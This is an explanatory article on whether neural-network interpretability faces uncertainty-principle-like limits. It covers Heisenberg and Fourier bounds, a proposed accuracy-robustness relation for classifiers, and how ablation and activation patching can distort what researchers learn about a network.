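# Are There Fundamental Limits to Neural Network Interpretability, Like the Uncertainty Principle in Physics?

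## What an uncertainty principle says, and what one for neural networks would have to say

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A trained network is a fixed list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can inspect every entry, but the numbers alone rarely explain why the network gave one answer and not another. Better tools may solve this problem, or some of the difficulty may be permanent, in the way that quantum mechanics rules out a particle with both a precise position and a precise momentum, however good the laboratory. To judge the second possibility, we need to be clear about what the uncertainty principle says, because popular accounts tend to mix several different claims.

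### Networks and explanations of them

A neural network is a function built from layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a numerical code for each word in a sentence. In the simplest design, each unit of a layer (a *neuron*) multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, a layer computes

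h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the layer's input, W the table of weights, b the constants and φ the non-linear function. The numbers in h are the layer's *activations*, and they become the input of the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the final outputs fit a large set of examples. After that the weights stay put, while the activations change with every new input. Large language models have billions of weights, and no engineer chose them by hand.

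An *explanation* of a network is a description of the network, or of part of its behaviour, meant to help a person understand it. Researchers produce several kinds. An *attribution* scores how much each input variable contributed to an output. For a network that screens loan applications, those variables might include income and existing debt. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. (In work on attribution, "feature" just means an input variable.) A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. A *surrogate model* is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate the network.

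All of these can be wrong. *Faithfulness* usually means how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, but this can refer to the network's outputs or to its inner steps. The difference matters because a surrogate may agree with the network on every output and still compute those outputs differently, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms.

### Heisenberg's relation and where it comes from

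Werner Heisenberg introduced the principle in 1927 with a thought experiment. Locating an electron under a microscope requires bouncing light off it, and light of a shorter wavelength gives a sharper picture but changes the electron's momentum more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle* sets out the improved version from Heisenberg's 1930 lectures. With light of wavelength λ and a lens of aperture angle ε, the microscope resolves the electron's position to about λ/sin ε. The scattered photon may have entered the lens from any direction within that angle, which leaves the electron's momentum uncertain by about h sin ε/λ, where h is Planck's constant. The product of the two uncertainties is about h, because the wavelength and aperture cancel.

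That argument is about a measurement. The inequality in the textbooks, which Earle Kennard proved later in 1927, is about something else:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is h/2π, and Δx and Δp are the standard deviations of position and momentum across many particles prepared in the same way. An experimenter could measure position on half of these particles and momentum on the other half, never both on the same particle. Even with perfect instruments, the product of the two standard deviations would be at least ħ/2. Conlon, Shajilal and colleagues (2026), in *100 ± Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty*, call this a *preparation* uncertainty relation because it limits the states that anyone can prepare.

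Howard Robertson's general form of 1929 shows where the limit comes from. In quantum mechanics each measurable quantity corresponds to an operator, a rule that turns one state into another, and the order in which one applies two operators can matter, as it does when one turns a book first about one axis and then about another. The commutator [A, B] = AB − BA records the difference. Robertson proved that for any two quantities A and B

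ΔA ΔB ≥ ½ |⟨[A, B]⟩|

where the angle brackets stand for the average in the given state. For position and momentum the commutator is the constant iħ, and Kennard's inequality drops out. The proof, as Conlon and colleagues present it, takes little more than the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the lengths of two vectors, multiplied together, are never less than the size of their inner product. The two vectors are (A − ⟨A⟩)ψ and (B − ⟨B⟩)ψ, where ψ is the state, and their lengths are exactly ΔA and ΔB.

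A simpler argument shows why perfect sharpness in both is out of reach. A quantity has zero spread only in an *eigenstate*, a state that the operator merely multiplies by a number. Suppose some state were an eigenstate of position and of momentum at once. Applying both operators would then multiply it by the same two numbers in either order, so the difference between the two orders would be zero. But the commutator has to multiply every state by iħ, which is not zero. There is no such state, and so there is nothing for a better instrument to find. (On some interpretations, such as David Bohm's, each single particle does have an exact position and momentum. Even there, no one can prepare a collection of particles with spreads below the limit.)

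Kennard's lower bound is the same for every state, but Robertson's depends on the state. In an eigenstate of A, Robertson's bound is zero even when A and B don't commute, so the inequality only requires the product of the spreads to be at least zero, which is always true. Conlon and colleagues also object that computing Robertson's bound requires the full state and both operators, which are enough to compute the two spreads directly. A bound is useful in practice only if finding it takes less information or less work than finding the quantities it bounds. A proposed limit on explaining neural networks could be useless for the same reason, if computing it required the analysis it was supposed to limit.

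### Disturbance is a separate claim

*Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (Werner and Farrelly, 2019) points out that Heisenberg's paper contains both ideas, the disturbance from the photon and the spread in the state, without separating them. It sorts the later theorems into limits on preparation and limits on joint measurement, and the second group includes the trade-off between a measurement's accuracy and the disturbance it causes. According to *No Information Without Disturbance* (2007), the relations for preparation, joint measurement and disturbance all follow from the fact that the quantities do not commute.

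Still, the disturbance claim has proved much harder to pin down. In 2003 Masanao Ozawa defined the error of a position measurement as the root-mean-square difference between the reading and the position, and defined the disturbance of momentum similarly. He found that the product of the two has no positive lower bound. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a particle starts near a known point and moves freely for a long time t. Its position is then very nearly its momentum times t/m, where m is its mass, so measuring its momentum also reveals its position, without disturbing the momentum. In 2013 Paul Busch, Pekka Lahti and Reinhard Werner instead defined error and disturbance by comparing whole probability distributions with and without the joint measurement. They took the worst case over all states, separately for position and momentum, and recovered the lower bound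 of ħ/2.

These results do not contradict each other, because they concern different quantities. The second has a limitation familiar from worst-case theorems in computing. It takes the worst state separately for each quantity, so it does not rule out a particular state for which error and disturbance are both tiny. According to the Encyclopedia entry, neither result satisfactorily captures what Heisenberg had in mind, and the question is still open.

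For neural networks, this distinction means that whether two properties of a network exclude each other is a separate question from whether an experiment changes what it studies. The first question would remain even if experiments never changed what they studied.

### Limits on signals that hide nothing

The preparation relation follows from a property of all waves, as Niels Bohr's 1928 derivation shows. A short wave packet can only be made by adding waves with a large range of wave numbers (the number of waves per unit length), and the packet's length times that range is at least about 1. Quantum mechanics is needed only to convert wave number to momentum. A particle's momentum is h times its wave number, so the packet's length times its range of momentum is at least about h.

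The same holds for sound. The *Fourier transform* rewrites a signal as a sum of pure tones, which have no beginning or end. Building a click takes many tones that cancel at every moment but one. Even if every sample of the click is recorded exactly, the click cannot be both short in time and narrow in frequency.

David Donoho and Philip Stark gave this a form in 1989 that involves only counting. Take a signal of N samples, x₀ to x_(N−1), not all of them zero. Its transform also has N entries:

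X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N)

Let T be the number of non-zero samples and F the number of non-zero frequencies. Then

T · F ≥ N

Wigderson and Wigderson (2020) give a short proof in *The uncertainty principle*. Each X_k is a sum of samples, each multiplied by a number of size 1, so no frequency is larger than T times the largest sample. The inverse transform has the same form with an extra factor of 1/N, so no sample is larger than F/N times the largest frequency. Together, these bounds imply that the largest sample is at most TF/N times itself, which is only possible if TF is at least N.

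If N = 1024, a signal with 4 non-zero samples must contain at least 1024/4 = 256 frequencies. Four pulses of equal height at samples 0, 256, 512 and 768 meet this bound exactly, because their terms add up at every fourth frequency and cancel at all the others. If the same pulses are at samples 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead, their terms cancel at only three frequencies, so the signal contains the other 1021. Most signals with 4 non-zero samples are also far above the bound.

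How close a signal can get to the lower bound depends on the factors of N. Four evenly spaced pulses reach it because 4 divides 1024. Tao proved in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order* that when N is prime, a much stronger condition holds, T + F ≥ N + 1. If the recording were three samples shorter, its length would be 1021, which is prime, and any signal with 4 non-zero samples would need at least 1018 frequencies. With 1024 samples, 256 can be enough.

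Counting non-zero entries is a crude way to measure spread, since an entry of one millionth counts as much as any other. Entropy is gentler. Square the size of each sample, scale the squares so that they add up to 1, and treat the result as a probability distribution. Its Shannon entropy is 0 bits if everything sits on one sample and 10 bits if the signal spreads evenly over all 1024. Do the same for the frequencies. Hans Maassen and Jos Uffink proved in 1988 that the sum of two such entropies has a floor:

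H(time) + H(frequency) ≥ −2 log₂ c

The constant c is the largest overlap between a member of one description and a member of the other. Here the members are single-sample pulses and pure tones, all scaled to length 1, and their overlap is 1/√1024, or 1/32, so the two entropies must add up to at least 10 bits. The four evenly spaced pulses again meet this bound exactly, with 2 bits in time and 8 in frequency. (An earlier bound by David Deutsch gives only about 1.9 bits for the same case.) The Donoho–Stark bound follows because a distribution over T points has an entropy of at most log₂ T.

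The choice of measure affects which states an uncertainty principle rules out. A standard deviation depends heavily on the far tails of a distribution, so Kennard's inequality alone would permit a state with nearly all of its probability in a tiny region of position and nearly all of it in a tiny region of momentum, provided the tails were long enough. Other inequalities, which measure the width of the region that holds most of the probability, exclude such a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Kennard's formula does not capture the central idea of the uncertainty principle.

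Very little of this depends on waves. Wigderson and Wigderson show that the counting bound needs only two properties of the Fourier transform: no entry of its matrix is larger than 1, and the transform can be undone without greatly enlarging any values. Many other matrices have these properties. A large random rotation, suitably scaled, has them with high probability, and its lower bound is only slightly weaker, of order N/log N. Activations are lists of numbers, so this already gives a kind of uncertainty principle for networks. If only a handful of a wide layer's neurons are active, the same activations written in randomly rotated coordinates must have many non-zero entries. This result is rather dull because nobody wants an explanation in random coordinates. The more interesting versions compare two dictionaries that someone might want to use, and Riegler and Bölcskei (2018) develop the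 general theory for them in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*.

### What is left of the analogy

Someone who holds a network's weights is in much the same position as the engineer with the click on disk. They can read every weight to the last digit, copy the file, run the copy on the same input a thousand times, and record each activation. A physicist with a single electron in an unknown state cannot copy that state, and measuring it gives her one outcome and changes the electron. Repeated runs of a network can differ in their last digits because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, but an engineer can keep the order constant. Many companies also keep their weights private, which is a serious obstacle for outsiders, but one the companies could remove by granting access.

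So a fundamental limit on interpretability would have to come from something other than hidden facts about the network. The shortest exact description of a large network may still be too long for a person to take in. A short explanation might exist but take an impractical amount of computation to find. Several conflicting explanations might fit the network equally well, with no evidence to decide between them. Or the requirements people set for an explanation might contradict each other, so that no method could meet them all. The signal bounds are closest to the first possibility, because they limit how short a description can be even when everything about the object is known.

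Claims of this kind differ a great deal in strength, and four questions help to sort them.

1. Is there a proof? An inequality with stated assumptions survives any change of tools. Suppose instead that someone tests ten current methods and finds that the shorter explanations are the less faithful ones. That is evidence of a trade-off, but an eleventh method could shift it.
2. Does the claim bound two quantities of one object? Δx and Δp belong to the same state, and T and F to the same signal. A theorem that one quantity can never fall below some value may matter more in practice, but it is not an uncertainty principle. Neither is a comparison between one network and another.
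3. Does it hold for every trained network, or only for some? Kennard's floor holds for all states, while Robertson's can vanish for particular ones. Many impossibility theorems in computer science are *worst-case results*: they show that some instance is hard or impossible, and leave open whether the networks that people actually train are like that instance.
4. Does it concern the network, or one method of explaining it? The four evenly spaced pulses need 256 entries in a description that allows nothing but frequencies. In English, "a pulse every 256 samples" is enough.

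## The proposed uncertainty relation between accuracy and robustness

The most literal attempt to apply Heisenberg's formula to neural networks comes from Jun-Jie Zhang of the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an, Deyu Meng of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and their colleagues. Since 2022 they have argued that the inequality that governs position and momentum also prevents a network from being both extremely accurate and extremely hard to fool.

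### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. It uses the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and large when it does not. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the input lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. The attacker moves each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

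X′ = X + ε · sign(∇l(X, Y))

where X is the image, Y its correct label and l the loss.

*On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022) gives an example with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's *test accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images it labelled correctly, was 90.78%. Its accuracy after an attack, called *robust accuracy*, was only 3.67% with ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. The network labelled one red car "automobile" with 99.99% confidence before the attack and "airplane" with 54.53% confidence afterward. Several earlier studies had found that classifiers with higher test accuracy tend to have lower robust accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether any network could avoid this trade-off.

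### Turning the loss into a wave function

Fix a label Y, such as "car", and treat the loss as a function of the image alone. Dividing it by a constant gives

ψ(X) = l(X, Y)/√β, with β = ∫ l(X, Y)² dX

so that ψ² adds up to 1 over all inputs, as the square of a wave function does. Each label has its own ψ, which Zhang and colleagues call a neural packet. The value of pixel i, written xᵢ, takes the place of position. The derivative ∂/∂xᵢ takes the place of momentum, and they call it the attack operator because applying it to the loss produces the gradient that the attacker uses. These two operators fail to commute in the same way as position and momentum, so Robertson's inequality gives

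σ_x σ_p ≥ ½

In 2022 they left out the factor −i that the quantum momentum operator carries. Without it the mean square of the attack operator comes out negative, and its standard deviation is an imaginary number. Their 2026 paper puts the factor back. The two spreads are then ordinary quantities:

σ_x² = ∫ (xᵢ − μ)² ψ² dX

σ_p² = ∫ (∂ψ/∂xᵢ)² dX

where μ is the average of xᵢ under the weighting ψ². So σ_x measures how widely the high-loss inputs are scattered along pixel i, and σ_p is the typical size of the gradient divided by the typical size of the loss.

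The proof applies Robertson's argument to the functions (xᵢ − μ)ψ and ∂ψ/∂xᵢ. Their inner product is −½ if ψ falls to zero at the edges of the input range.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to accuracy and robustness by imagining a classifier that separates cars from deer. If the packets for the two classes are narrow, they overlap little and the classifier makes few mistakes. But narrow packets have widely spread gradients, and the gradients of the two classes overlap, so an attacker can more easily push a car into the deer region. Wide packets make the classifier less accurate but harder to attack.

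### What the group measured

In the 2022 experiments, they trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and three on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They attacked the test images with a stronger method that takes four small gradient steps, and recorded both accuracies after 1 and 50 *epochs*, or passes through the training data.

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy, epoch 1 → 50 (%) | Robust accuracy, epoch 1 → 50 (%) |
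|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvNet | 97.31 → 98.72 | 41.44 → 53.74 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 98.65 → 99.57 | 90.88 → 98.27 |
| MNIST | YGCNN | 97.35 → 99.19 | 59.84 → 45.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 45.71 → 63.07 | 12.49 → 2.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 70.42 → 86.86 | 10.67 → 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet | 67.71 → 86.61 | 10.64 → 0.08 |

Two of the three MNIST networks improved in both accuracy and robustness, and the ResNet ended up with 99.57% and 98.27%, which does not look much like a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues reply that a lower bound only creates a trade-off for a network close to it. That is true of any inequality of this form, but they use the same accuracies that the bound is supposed to explain to judge how close each network is to it. They take a rise in both as a sign that the network was far from the bound, and a rise in one with a fall in the other as a sign that it was close,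 so no outcome would have counted against the idea.

All three CIFAR-10 networks show the predicted pattern, but their robust accuracy was already close to chance before it fell during training. It was only 10–13% after one epoch, and guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

The group also cites a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers by Dong Su and colleagues, in which the more accurate models were generally easier to fool. This is good evidence of a tendency across networks, but not of a limit on how accurate and robust any single network can be.

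Zhang and Meng (2024), in *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities*, went further and estimated both spreads. They trained three small convolutional networks, one on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, for 50 epochs and approximated the integrals by random sampling. They report MNIST results for the digit 8, which borders the most other classes, and CIFAR-10 results averaged over all classes. During training, the spread in the input shrank and the spread in the gradient grew, while test accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. The pattern was clearer for image features than for raw pixels, where both spreads fluctuated a lot. They attribute some of the irregularity to the computation the integrals require, which limited them to small networks.

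These measurements are more relevant than the accuracies alone. But many quantities change steadily over 50 epochs, and any two of them will look related. A better test would hold training time constant, deliberately change one spread, and check whether robustness changes too.

### From spread to accuracy

The proof doesn't assume that ψ comes from a trained network. It works equally well for a network with random weights, or for any smooth bump that fades out at the edges. Any conclusion specific to neural networks therefore depends on the two further steps, which infer high accuracy from a narrow packet and fragility from spread-out gradients. The group supports both steps only with pictures and correlations.

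The first step seems doubtful because the integral in σ_x runs over every possible image, and nearly all possible images look like television static. Test accuracy depends only on the network's answers to real photographs, which make up a tiny part of that space, so changing all of those answers could leave σ_x almost the same. The car-and-deer picture is also odd, because with the usual loss for classifiers, the loss for the label "car" is high wherever the network gives "car" a low probability. The packet for "car" therefore covers more or less everything except cars, and its width has no obvious connection to how well the network recognises them.

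The inequality can also fail because pixel values are bounded. They run from 0 to 1, and the loss need not be zero when a pixel is completely black or white. If the loss does not depend on pixel i, its gradient along that pixel is zero everywhere, so σ_p = 0, while σ_x is 1/√12, or about 0.29. Their product is therefore zero, not at least ½. Real classifiers often come close to this case, since changing one pixel of a photograph usually makes little difference to them. Setting the loss to zero outside the permitted range restores the inequality, but only because ψ then jumps at the boundary, which makes σ_p infinite whatever the network is like. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, the group acknowledges that the constant may differ from ½ when inputs are bounded.

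A more direct objection is that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any one pixel, and suppose that every real photograph of a car is more than 2ε away from every real photograph of a deer. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest real photograph is right about all the real photographs. If an attacker alters a photograph of a car by at most ε, it is still within ε of a real car photograph and more than ε from any real deer photograph, so its label stays the same. The two distances being compared vary continuously with the input, and by a classical theorem that Zhang and colleagues mention, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Therefore a network that is both accurate and robust exists. Its normalised loss obeys the same inequality as that of every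 other function that meets the edge condition, so the inequality does not rule out having both properties.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured whether real datasets are separated like this. They found that the classes in common image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, are more than twice the usual attack size apart. They concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in these datasets and attributed it to how people train networks.

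Other explanations of the trade-off start from the fact that a good classifier can exist and still be hard to find from a limited number of examples. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution where accuracy and robustness provably conflict. In their example, one cue is hard to alter but sometimes wrong, while many other cues are individually weak but almost perfect when added together. The most accurate classifier relies on the weak cues, so a tiny change to each of them can reverse its answer. Their theorem applies to every classifier, but only for data of that kind. These explanations attribute the trade-off to the kind or amount of data, so they predict when it should ease, whereas the uncertainty relation applies to all data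 equally and gives no such prediction.

### The 2026 version and hallucination

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, rebuilt the argument and extended it to *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. They consider any one direction in the input space instead of one pixel, and they give ψ a complex phase that depends on the loss L. The phase brings a new term into the bound:

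(Δx)² (Δp)² ≥ ¼ + Cov(x, g)²

Here x is the input's position along the chosen direction, g is the slope of the loss along it, and Cov is their covariance, weighted toward high-loss inputs. The group proposes that vision models become fragile when they operate close to this bound. It also proposes that language models hallucinate when they operate far above it, because a prompt only weakly tied to the loss allows too many continuations.

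The supplement also shows what Δp consists of:

(Δp)² = Var(g) + Var(∂ log L)

With this formula, the theorem splits into two inequalities. The first, (Δx)² Var(g) ≥ Cov(x, g)², is the rule that a correlation can never exceed 1. The second, (Δx)² Var(∂ log L) ≥ ¼, is the inequality from 2022. Adding them gives the new bound. The spread of the slope g therefore has no minimum beyond what its covariance with x requires. Multiplying the loss by one thousandth makes every slope a thousand times smaller but leaves the second inequality unchanged. On accuracy, the paper claims only that a thinner band of high-loss inputs "typically" goes with fewer errors.

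Computing Δx and Δp for a large model would be very expensive, so the experiments use a substitute, the cosine of the angle between an input and its gradient:

|x · p| / (‖x‖ ‖p‖)

where x is now the whole input and p the whole gradient. It takes one pass backwards through the network. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the cosine fell towards zero during training for images that the networks classified correctly and stayed higher for the ones they got wrong. Small steps along the gradient generally raised it and lowered accuracy. This may well be a useful warning sign, but it cannot show how close a network is to the bound. The supplement notes that a state can sit exactly on the bound with zero correlation or with a large one.

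The group then tried to improve robustness by masking the pixels that contribute most to the cosine during training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 85.27% test accuracy and reached 77.55% against a standard 20-step attack, compared with 0.01% against the same attack without masking. But when the attacker followed the gradient of a different loss, the masked network's accuracy fell to 1.28%. Adding a penalty on the network's output scores raised that figure to 43.29%, but accuracy against a strong attack on the original loss was then 36.92%. TRADES, an established method that trains on adversarial examples, had 74.57% test accuracy and at least 42.27% under every attack in the comparison. Attackers can choose whichever loss works best, so robustness is a property of the classifier's answers, whereas the uncertainty relation concerns the gradient of one loss.

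To test hallucination, the group gave 500 undergraduate mathematics problems to deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5, an open language model, and computed the cosine from the prompt before the model began to answer. Five other language models judged whether each answer contained confident but wrong or unsupported reasoning. A low cosine predicted such answers with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.79). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's *logit margin*, which measures how clearly it prefers its top choice for the next word, did about as well at 0.685 and can be computed without the uncertainty principle. Even the loss on the prompt, which scored 0.35, would have scored 0.65 with its sign reversed.

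In a second test, the group had five phrasings for each of 100 problems and picked the one with the highest cosine. That phrasing was among the judges' best in 83% of cases, compared with 81% when picking by the margin. The cosine had a larger advantage in how far the chosen phrasing fell below the best one in quality, on average 0.433 compared with 0.591 for the margin.

Even a much better predictor would not support the theory here, because the theory attributes hallucination to the model being far above the bound, and a lower bound does not constrain anything far above it. Zhang and colleagues do make one testable prediction, which is that suppressing hallucination too hard in training might make language models as sensitive to small changes in wording as vision models are to small changes in pixels.

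### Behaviour and knowledge

Even if all these gaps were closed, and accuracy and robustness did limit each other in every network, this would be an important fact about how networks behave, but it would not limit what an observer can find out about them. Zhang and Meng say that a network cannot measure its input and the gradient with certainty at the same time. But the fast gradient sign method works only because an attacker with the weights can calculate the exact gradient at a known input. Both spreads in the relation describe a function over the whole space of inputs, and a fragile classifier can be as open to inspection as a robust one.

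Riss (2025), in *Representational Interference and the Limits of Abstract Representation*, comes closer to the subject of explanation, though from philosophy. His "Representational Uncertainty Principle" holds that the more precisely we define a representation, the less well it adapts to context. In one example, a zoo visitor calls an animal an African elephant because it came from a zoo in Cairo, while another sees its small ears and insists it is an Asian elephant. The first visitor combines two words by a fixed rule, and the second lets everything in view influence what the words mean. Riss compares the fixed definition to a narrow slit that a wave has to pass through, and suggests that explaining an AI system involves a similar step, from many signals interacting at once to one explicit description.

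He presents this as a structural analogy. He derives no inequality, defines no measure of precision or adaptability, and states that the principle does not predict measurable outcomes. His examples make it plausible that narrow definitions often fail in unusual situations, but they do not show that some adaptability must always be lost, or how much.

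## Does examining a network disturb it?

In popular accounts, Heisenberg's principle is usually the claim that nobody can measure a thing without changing it. Whether this holds for neural networks depends on what the researcher does. Recording activations doesn't change a network, but recordings alone rarely show what the network uses an activation for. To find out, researchers overwrite the activation and watch the output. Overwriting it can put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

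### Reading activations

A computer running a network has to calculate every activation, so recording one only means saving a copy. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded a billion activation vectors from a middle layer of an open language model as it processed web pages. The recording did not change the weights, and anyone with the same model and pages could repeat the run.

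The last digits can still differ between runs because rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. On a graphics chip, the order can depend on how many users' requests the chip is processing together. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this dependence as a primary reason that most hosted language models seem to behave randomly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that these tiny differences can change the next word when the top candidates are nearly tied. Higher precision makes this less likely. Rounding errors occur whether or not anyone is recording, so they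 are noise rather than a disturbance caused by the recording.

Companies that keep their weights private may also withhold other records. The researchers in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) could see only part of the reasoning text for most of the models they studied. This limits what outsiders know about a model but does not change the model.

### Replacing an activation

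Suppose a recording shows that one activation is higher for French landmarks than for Italian ones. The network might use this activation to name the right city, or might ignore it. Researchers commonly test this in two ways. *Ablation* overwrites the activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input, such as zero. *Activation patching* overwrites it with its value from a run on a different input.

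*PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with three runs of a language model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change.

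A toy version shows how much depends on the replacement value. Let the activation be a single number, 4 for Italian landmarks and 6 for French ones, with both kinds equally common. The rest of the network subtracts 5 and answers "Paris" if the result is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. For the Colosseum prompt, the possible tests give these results:

| Replacement | Activation | Score | Answer |
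|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 4 | −1 | Rome |
| Zero | 0 | −5 | Rome |
| Mean over all landmarks | 5 | 0 | Undecided |
| Value from the Eiffel Tower prompt | 6 | +1 | Paris |
| Value from a Trevi Fountain prompt | 4 | −1 | Rome |

Zero ablation suggests that the activation is irrelevant, mean ablation suggests that the network can't produce a clear answer without it, and the Eiffel Tower patch suggests that it controls the answer. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, but zero is not a neutral value for this network because it lies far on the Italian side.

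*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the same thing in a slightly larger model. The model was compiled from a known algorithm, so its true workings were not in doubt. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries each character's position to a later component. Zero ablation destroys this information and the model fails, so the connection seems essential. But the positions are the same for every text, so patching in the value from another text changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit by patching but checked the results against the zero-ablation answer, so their three search algorithms appeared to miss part of it. Measured against the patching answer, all three could recover the circuit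 perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the other name. Its discoverers had replaced the components outside the circuit with mean activations and found that the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole network did.

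Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the methods disagree. Overwriting an activation deletes information, but it can also insert false information, which they call *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least damage. Random values unrelated to the input cannot do better, because their expected damage is an average over constants and so cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. They tested this on the same name task in GPT-2. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value from another prompt chosen at random. Most of the damage that the older methods measured therefore came from spoofing. Even the best constant may still insert a little false information.

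The choice of ablation method may matter less when researchers remove a whole circuit at once. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five language models on six tasks, using both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of large components, and at 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how the circuit was found. Their main conclusions were the same with either method. This suggests that comparisons between circuits are fairly robust to the choice, though the two methods can still disagree about a single component.

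### States the network never reaches

Real activations are long lists of numbers that tend to vary together, so replacing some of them can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. A patch that takes the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from zero is r√2.

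They then looked for such departures in Llama language models, using three common interventions. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximate copies of them. The third, *distributed alignment search*, learns which directions correspond to a chosen variable and patches only those. For each method, they compared between 400 and 2,000 altered activations per layer with natural ones. They used the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. Under all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison group of natural activations was.

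Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer ignores a direction entirely, a change along it has no effect on what that layer computes. But a shift can also produce the expected answer by the wrong route, and Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. It receives four numbers, and class A has the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Three hidden units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit computes

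x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

and outputs zero unless the result is positive, which it never is for these four inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the network answers "A". A researcher who saw only the answer would conclude that the patch had triggered the usual mechanism for class A, but no natural input of either class uses that unit. (For the second class-B input, the answer changes through a unit that class A does use.)

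Averages are no safer in this network. All three hidden units output zero for the mean of the two class-A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), as they do for class B.

It is unclear how often this happens in trained networks. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts, Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how common that is in practice. The paper takes a real model and adds pathways that have no effect when the model runs on the benchmark prompts. This leaves the model's natural computation unchanged and gives researchers a known answer against which to check their methods.

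Patching may also understate an activation's role. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull altered activations back towards natural ones. If so, a patch that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the network did not use the activation.

### Keeping interventions realistic

One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while choosing what to patch. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search that grows as a patched activation moves away from natural activations with the same variable values. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of the interventions still had the intended effect. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.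 They caution that a smaller shift makes a hidden pathway less likely but does not rule it out.

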